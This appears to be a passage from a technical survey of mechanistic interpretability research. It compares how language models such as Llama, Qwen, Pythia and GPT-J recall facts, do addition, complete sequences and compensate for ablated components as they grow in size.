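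Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 facts about single-token subjects, which don't have to be assembled from several tokens. Early attention still had stronger effects in the small Qwen models than in the GPT family. However, a head can attend to its own position, so its clean output may carry the identity of a single-token subject too. The results may also depend on the corruption method. Choe and colleagues used random noise, and in Zhang and Nanda's tests, noise made MLP layers look more important than swapping subjects did.

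Model family also predicts the pattern only roughly. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B behaved like most GPT models. In GPT-2 Large, early attention contributed significantly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results, but the other distillations mostly resembled their base models, which suggests that later training leaves the pattern largely unchanged.

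Model size explains the difference between the two groups even less. Early attention was prominent in Qwen models at both 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama models at 1 and 8 billion relied on early MLP layers. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of heads, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of these distinguished the groups. Grouped-query attention, which Venkatesh linked to more concentrated circuits, doesn't distinguish them either, because the Llama models in the comparison also use it.

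### How many layers one fact needs

Hochman and colleagues studied 2,000 facts in each of two models of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, without using random noise. Their first experiment freezes the stream at the subject's tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", after a chosen layer and gives every later layer that frozen version. The subject needs no more processing after the earliest layer where the stream can be frozen and the model still answers "Paris".

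In the second experiment, Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers that are needed before that point. They passed the subject through only a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers activity from a prompt about a different subject, such as the Colosseum. They skipped as many layers as they could while the model still answered correctly, and called the result a minimal path, meaning that each layer in it is needed. When they searched again without requiring the path to end early, they often found a second path.

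| Average or share over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose main path skips at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

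Llama and Qwen both finish processing the subject early, as the account built on GPT models predicts. But the step from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" is spread over several layers in both models, and Qwen uses a larger and more scattered set than Llama does.

The results also indicate that extraction often starts before enrichment is complete. If enrichment finished first, the final state at "Tower" should be enough for the later layers to produce the answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only that state and took everything earlier from the other subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In at least half of the main paths in each model, some layer along the path also had to send information to later tokens.

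The second paths are harder to interpret. They show that deeper layers can contribute the fact when the experiment forces them to, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use these layers this way in normal operation. The depth of the second paths also depends on the method. In Llama they ended at layer 13.9 on average, but at layer 17.7 when the team no longer fed the skipped layers another subject's activity, while the main paths barely changed. Because the method tests each layer as a whole, it also cannot show whether attention or the MLP in that layer contributes the fact.

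### Relation heads in models up to 70 billion parameters

For the last step, the widest evidence comes from the survey in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, which covers six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B. Its method, called MAPS, needs no prompts. It multiplies a head's value and output matrices by the embedding of one token and the unembedding of another, to get a score for how strongly the head would promote the second token on reading the first:

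score(s, t) = embedding(s) × W(value) × W(output) × unembedding(t)

A relation is a list of token pairs, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". A head's relation score is the share of pairs in which the right target is among the highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The cutoff is usually the top 10, but it is the top 25 for Llama because its vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%.

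The survey tested 20 relations and found heads that implemented relations in every category, mostly in the middle and upper layers. For the relations it compared in detail, the best heads in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar scores. Heads in larger models were generally more specialised. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the identified heads implemented relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 8B also had 11%, so the drop may partly reflect Llama's design.

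Removing these heads also makes the models' answers less accurate. In Pythia 12B, removing up to 150 of the heads with the highest scores for "country to capital" reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90% when the high-scoring heads were removed. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but for nine of 11 relations they were still larger than the drops from removing random heads and the drops on unrelated tasks.

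These results support the extraction step but also complicate it. A head that turns the raw embedding of "France" into "Paris" has part of the association in its own weights, so it isn't just copying an attribute that MLP layers have already added. This is closer to the additive account than to a strict division between MLP storage and attention retrieval.

The weights also predict what heads write to the residual stream better for some kinds of facts than for others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's score and what it wrote was 0.85 for countries and capitals but only 0.44 for works and their locations, the relation most like the Eiffel Tower and its city. Individual heads may also gain and lose fact-specific roles during training. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads changed roles in this way far more than MLP layers did.

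### Facts spread over readable neurons

A fact spread over many layers and heads might be impossible to read from any one of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined this at the level of single neurons, with examples from Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than which inputs activate it, and switched neurons off to test their conclusions.

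They found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatically generated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John", so a researcher relying on that description would have missed the neuron's contribution to both facts.

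For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean that a researcher could find neurons whose outputs relate to Paris, France or towers, but no single neuron that contains the fact that the tower is in Paris. The fact would then be a sum of readable parts, as in the additive account, but at a finer scale. Some of those parts may be duplicates, since earlier work cited in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* found several neurons that redundantly carry the same fact.

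Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the best unit for studying factual recall. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues compared neurons with features, which are directions in a model's activity that stand for recognisable properties. They found that features had more influence on the facts a model expressed and were easier to interpret. They attribute this to neurons responding to unrelated inputs, whereas Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both can be true, since a neuron may respond to a mixture of inputs and still add much the same thing to the residual stream each time. Even if neurons are readable, features could still divide up a fact more neatly.

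### Which steps recur

Outside the GPT family, the early processing at the subject's last token is the best-supported part of the account. It appears in Llama and Qwen, in small models and in models with eight billion parameters or more. Late heads that promote the right kind of attribute also recur in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the survey that found them didn't include Qwen. The step in between, which passes the relation to the end of the prompt, has the least support because none of these cross-family comparisons tested it separately.

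Model families differ in how their early layers divide the work. Qwen depends more on early attention than most GPT and Llama models do, and it uses more layers to process a subject. These differences don't follow model size, so the account may apply more reliably to a larger model from a familiar family than to a small model from a new one. Researchers could test whether Qwen's early heads store facts or only deliver the subject to the MLP layers by using path patching with swapped subjects to send the heads' clean output to the MLP layers alone. If that restored most of the answer, the account of the enrichment step would hold for Qwen too.

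## Arithmetic and ordered sequences

A model has to memorise that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because it can't derive that from anything else. It could either memorise sums or calculate them. Researchers have worked out in detail how a very small network does one kind of addition, so they can check whether language models use the same algorithm, or at least represent numbers in the same way.

### Addition on a circle

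In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of all pairs. It memorised those first and only much later began to get the remaining pairs right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The trained network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. If w is the angle for one unit, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

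cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

The output matrices then score every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock, one hour is 30°. To add 4 hours to 10 o'clock, the method starts with 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 120° (cosine −0.5, sine 0.87). The first two formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the position of 2 o'clock. But 3 o'clock scores almost as high, so a small error could change the answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other values of w and adds the scores. Here is the effect of adding a second circle, on which each hour is 150°:

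| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the best wrong one grows from 0.13 to 1.

Nanda and colleagues' main network used five values of w, which they call key frequencies. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

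Other networks trained on this task differ in the details. McCracken and colleagues note that the networks in the original study used between three and eight frequencies. The method above is the Clock algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues contrasted with the Pizza algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). A Pizza network starts from the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. For 1 and 3 o'clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the network has to double that angle to get 4. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between Clock and Pizza. Whether or not they are really two algorithms, both start by placing numbers on circles.

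### A helix in language models

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a language model also needs to represent how large a number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate the residual stream at a number a as

stream(a) ≈ C × [a, then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

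where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. The first entry grows with the number, and each pair of entries places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. The circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix.

To check that the models use this structure, the researchers gave them a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a reconstruction of the right one. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the layer where each version of the reconstruction worked best.

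| What they patched in | Gain in logit |
|---|---|
| The actual clean activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix keeps 86% of the effect with only nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the result doesn't come from the formula's flexibility alone. Removing the helix's dimensions did roughly as much damage as removing all activity at that point. But the helix did worse than the nine directions when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

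In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers convert it into logits. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, which the circles help explain. An error of 10 doesn't change a number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so those circles support the wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

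Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. They found helices for a and b as inputs and a helix for a + b as the output, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines in between. The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that Llama's different type of MLP layer may allow additional algorithms.

### A collection of heuristics

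Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B add, subtract, multiply and divide.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads move the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96, but it includes every MLP layer in full. It is more informative that the circuit still works with only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each middle or late MLP layer.

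Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the answer has a certain last digit, or when the two numbers are equal. Each one may add only a little to the logit of 158, but together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

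An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. The labels are approximate, because the researchers chose the patterns by hand and counted a 60% overlap between a neuron's activity and a pattern as a match. The ablations provide stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually did less damage to other sums. Removing the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. This happened in all four models, more strongly in Llama 3 70B than in GPT-J or Pythia.

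### Two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model whose size the company has not published. They used attribution graphs, which show how learned features in a model influence one another and the output. For "36+59=", the graph has two main routes:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
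- The other route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

An estimate near 92 leaves several candidates, but 95 is the only one close by that ends in 5.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside written sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which has published one volume a year since 1960. Volume 36 therefore appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

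### How far the accounts agree

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different conclusions. These conclusions largely describe different parts of the same process. The helix describes how the residual stream represents numbers, while the heuristics describe how neurons respond to them. A neuron active for answers ending in 5 could use the helix's circle with period 10, and a neuron active for a range of answers could use the line and the circle with period 100. In GPT-J, the inputs to the most important neurons do mostly repeat with the helix's four periods. The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku separate the same kinds of information, size and last digit.

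The match is imperfect. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to answers divisible by 8, which doesn't correspond to any of the four periods.

The main conflict is over how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. The Clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines in the same way for every pair of numbers, while a lookup table has a separate entry for each pair of digits. Either method could turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, so the patching experiments on GPT-J can't distinguish them. Researchers could instead ablate the neurons that matter most for sums such as 36 + 59. The resulting errors should mostly affect pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 if the model uses a table, but spread to other digits if it multiplies sines and cosines. The experiment with the journal's date favours a table in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it tested only one case.

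Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes digit directions with a rotational structure, so circular representations may matter in Llama models despite the weaker result for the Clock there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that swapping a number's activations between prompts in early to middle layers made the original answer less likely. This fits the general picture in which information about the numbers moves to the last token before later layers produce the answer, but the paper calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

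### Choosing a later year

The best-known number circuit in a small model compares two numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. On average, the model gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid years.

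Seven attention heads attend to the "32" and bring it to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers raise the logits of larger numbers. When the team replaced activity in the rest of the model with activity from sentences whose start year ended in 01, the circuit kept 89.5% of the original difference. No single neuron can make the comparison, because each neuron always raises and lowers the same years, and only the strength of the effect varies. But the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP layer roughly produce the comparison.

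This layout resembles the arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 70B, a model more than 500 times as large. In both, a few attention heads move the numbers, and many neurons in later MLP layers each contribute part of the answer.

The role of the number representation is less clear in GPT-2 small. The start years are arranged in order in the residual stream, but removing the dimensions that carry this order barely changed performance, whereas removing the helix from GPT-J greatly reduced it.

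The circuit is also not a general mechanism for comparing numbers. It worked for price ranges, but when a sentence gave the end year first and asked for the start year, GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted a later year. Hanna and colleagues didn't test larger models, but in Xu's ablations the most important type of head for this task differed between models.

### Successor heads

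Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "14" after "13". They scored each head from the model's weights, much as the MAPS survey later did for factual relations, but first passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer. A head passes for a token if the next item scores higher than every other item in the same sequence. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, months, days and letters.

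Successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia 1.4B, the successor head had the largest direct effect of any head in all 64 numbered lists tested. It also has other functions, such as completing acronyms, and succession accounted for only 38% of its total benefit on ordinary text.

To see what information the head uses, Gould and colleagues broke down the first MLP layer's output into features. The most important feature for a number was often what they call a mod-10 feature, shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the last digit of numerals, then applied it to number words, months, days and Roman numerals. It gave the right position in the sequence, modulo ten, for 94 of 102 items.

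The features also causally affect the head's output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head also favours larger numbers for reasons that the features don't capture. The edits didn't work for days or letters.

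The study concludes that similar features underlie successor heads in all cases, but it shows them in only three models: Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium. The evidence for a shared representation therefore covers a much narrower range of model sizes than the evidence for the heads.

### One representation, several circuits

Researchers have found a representation of the last digit in every language model they have closely examined for one, often very early in the network. The mod-10 features are present after Pythia's first MLP layer. The first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B contains a neuron for numbers ending in 8, and in GPT-J the helix becomes much more effective after the first layer. The mod-10 features may be ten points on the helix's circle with period 10, but no study appears to have compared the two in the same model.

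The components that use a model's representation of numbers depend on the task. In Pythia 1.4B, one attention head in the middle of the model produces the next number in a list, whereas late MLP layers produce the answer to a sum in GPT-J and Llama. Finding a familiar representation of numbers in a new model therefore doesn't show which circuit will use it.

Training text probably explains why the representation recurs. Language models learn from numbers written in base ten, and the helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The one-layer network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its key frequencies had no special connection to ten. If this explanation is right, the way a model splits numbers into tokens may matter more than its size. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 have a single token for each number in these experiments. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs extra steps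 to combine them. Neither the helix study nor the heuristics study tested a model that does this.

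## Redundancy, self-repair and circuit size as models grow

A larger model can contain every familiar type of attention head and still be hard to study if too many heads share each role for anyone to trace them all. Researchers usually test for this by counting how many heads they must ablate before a behaviour breaks. These counts are hard to interpret because other components often compensate for the ablated heads.

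### How a backup hides a component

In a hypothetical example, attention heads A and B can both copy the right answer to the output. B does little while A is working but takes over when A is removed.

| Heads ablated (all numbers invented) | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | |
| A | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
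| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Head A supplies most of the answer, but ablating it costs only 0.5. Adding the two single results predicts a loss of 0.7 from ablating both heads, and the real loss is 2.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

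For head A, that is −0.5 − (−2.0), or 1.5.

The same formula can give a high self-repair score even when there is no backup. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 1.4. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the loss is 0.6 and the self-repair is 1.4, although nothing has taken over the head's function. In this case, 0.6 is a fair measure of the head's net effect on the final output. With a true backup, a small loss understates the contribution of a head that normally performs most of the task.

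### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both kinds of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, a single later attention layer then contributed much more, which they called the Hydra effect, while the other attention layers barely changed.

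Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also responded by lowering it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed its backup name movers because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

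### Partial, noisy and possibly a side effect

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to seven billion parameters. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

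Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Heads that promote the same answer push the stream in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

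Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit of 10, and ablating it makes S/S′, the ratio of the final LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after, equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone makes up for 0.19 of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as only a rough guide. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect because it reduces the norm of the residual stream more than replacing the head's output with a realistic one does.

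Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama 7B, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, and the researchers concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether backup components switch on when a signal is removed. They gave four models with seven to nine billion parameters statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team weakened that signal in steps and measured how later neurons and other small components responded. If a component were a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, its response should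 stay flat and then jump. But 68 of 81 components changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened, and 52 of those had been opposing it from the start. This suggests that the main effect of ablation on these components is that they stop opposing the signal.

The relationship was linear only within the signal's normal range. The 81 components are also not a random sample, because the team selected ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit behaved the same way, so this kind of compensation occurs in both small and larger models.

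Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer wrote more. GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this pattern. GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation, for reasons largely unrelated to its size.

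### Whether self-repair grows with size

In the most direct test so far, self-repair was weaker in larger models. Had it been stronger, ablation would become less informative as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the name task on six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. Removing ten heads from each model would have done very different amounts of damage, so the team ablated heads until they had directly reduced the logit difference by about 0.8, roughly a fifth of its normal value. They then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

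| Pythia model | Removed directly | Lost at the output | Share repaired | Heads in the main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 |

A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the damage. The last column counts the heads that supplied 90% of the positive response.

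The three smallest models repaired all of the damage. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair came from two copy-suppression heads that stopped lowering the right name's score. In the next two sizes, copy-suppression heads contributed almost nothing, and the repair came from other attention heads. At one billion parameters, a single head did most of it.

The 12-billion-parameter model had the most responding heads, but the net change across all the surviving heads, excluding copy suppression, was only 0.07. When Gupta and colleagues held the 34 main responders at their normal output, the loss rose by another 0.30, so those heads were still helping to preserve the answer. The team suggests that other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the response, but has not tested this.

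The trend also appeared in another model family, OPT, when the team damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

These results cover one task and one training run per size, and most of the decline in the table happens in a single step, from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Size also can't be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues measured about 70% repair in a model nearly the same size as Pythia 6.9B, although they ablated whole layers and used factual prompts. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover in GPT-2 small increased with further training on the name task, even though the model's size didn't change.

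### Counting the heads it takes to break a behaviour

Venkatesh asked how many heads a researcher has to remove, and compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Each head still has its own queries and can attend to different positions.

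For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and then ablated them one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The tasks were the name task, copying in random repeated sequences, and recall of simple facts. The recall task had two versions, one using all the facts a model knew and one using only facts that every model in its family knew.

| Model | Names | Copying | Facts the model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
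|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh suggests that grouped attention may make large models easier to study than people assume. In the results, circuits do not consistently spread out as models grow. Qwen's counts stay low across a 14-fold range of model sizes, and Pythia's rise on only one of the tasks. The evidence that attention design is responsible for this is much weaker.

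### Why the comparison doesn't isolate attention design

Besides their different training, the two families had different prompts for the factual task: Pythia completed sentences, while Qwen answered questions.

Ablations in Qwen and Pythia probably also differ in size, because one ablation in Qwen may disable a whole group of heads. The top heads that Venkatesh lists for factual recall in the three Qwen models are each the first in their group, as expected if a single ablation removed the whole group and all its members tied for the top score. One ablation in Qwen would then equal six or seven in Pythia. The six ablations for copying could have removed up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, more than the 22 and 28 in the corresponding Pythia models.

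In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts was in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so damaging it may disrupt the model's processing of text in general. The two tasks have little in common, so their shared dependence on layer 0 makes general damage more likely. The smallest Qwen model is a partial exception because its decisive head for names was in the last layer.

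For the name task, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network as a control, and this did no harm. This shows that not every head is critical, but it doesn't show whether ablating other heads in layer 0 would have done the same damage. Xu drew random heads from the same layers as the suspected circuit, and in OLMoE ablating those heads alone cut copying accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, an effect that a mid-layer control could have missed.

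Measuring performance on ordinary text would also help. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, ablating four heads in the first layer ruined performance on a retrieval task but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating all 16 heads in that layer hurt retrieval only a little more but raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.96. Venkatesh doesn't report a comparable figure for Qwen.

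The results for Pythia 160M suggest a problem with the copying test. Venkatesh found no working induction heads in this model, which predicted the repeated token far worse than random guessing. But Xu reduced the same model's accuracy on a similar test from 4.7% to 0.05% by ablating two heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) measured an induction score of 0.978 for the model's best head, the highest among eight small models, and found that ablating that head significantly impaired copying. The model clearly has an induction circuit, so the "more than 20" in the table probably reflects the test rather than how the circuit is distributed.

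The name results have a similar weakness. Venkatesh measured normal logit differences of 0.41 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.55 for Pythia 6.9B, while Gupta and colleagues, using different sentences, measured about 4 in both models. When a model barely prefers the right name, removing two or three heads can easily eliminate 80% of that preference.

The factual results are also inconsistent. Venkatesh describes a sudden transition in Qwen, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model needs eight ablations and the larger ones need one, but the study's own table lists one for all three. A separate test supports some kind of difference, since damaging layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the others.

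Sharing keys and values may still concentrate circuits. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model that compresses keys and values in another way and found its induction heads together in one layer. The paper hypothesizes that the compression causes this. Results from Llama 3.1 models, which also use grouped attention, are evidence against concentration. A more concentrated circuit should be easier to break, but removing the heads that implement a factual relation often did less damage in these models than in Pythia 12B.

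### More components, but a smaller share

Xu's counts for induction are much lower than Venkatesh's. They come from a different procedure, which selects heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, then ablates them as a group.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads ablated | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 2 | 4.7% to 0.05% |
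| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% to 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% to 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.0% to 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 4.8% to 0% |

Xu gives the range as 3 to 11 ablated heads in models with up to one billion active parameters. Depending on the cutoff, ablating two heads is enough in OLMo 1B, while Pythia 1B needs 11 before accuracy reaches zero. Two models of the same size can therefore differ by more than Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B do. The test is also unstable at such low accuracies. In Pythia 1B, ablating random heads from the same layers gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, depending on which heads were drawn.

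Xu's largest models are smaller than the Pythia models in which Venkatesh needed 22 and 28 ablations, so induction could still become more distributed above one billion parameters. But 22 heads are 5.7% of all heads in Pythia 1.4B, and 28 are 2.7% of those in Pythia 6.9B. The factual results change even more when expressed as shares of all heads, falling from nearly all in Pythia 160M (135 of 144) to 9% in Pythia 6.9B (93 heads).

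Counts of connections follow the same pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits for one task kept 29% to 32% of all connections in Pythia 70M but only 2.5% to 3.2% in Pythia 1.4B. The larger model has about 70 times as many pairs of heads in different layers, so its circuit probably still contains several times more connections. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have larger name circuits. The share doesn't always fall, though. Under Gupta and colleagues' loose criterion, 98 heads in Pythia 410M and 266 in Pythia 6.9B count as helping to retrieve a name, which is 26% of all heads in each model.

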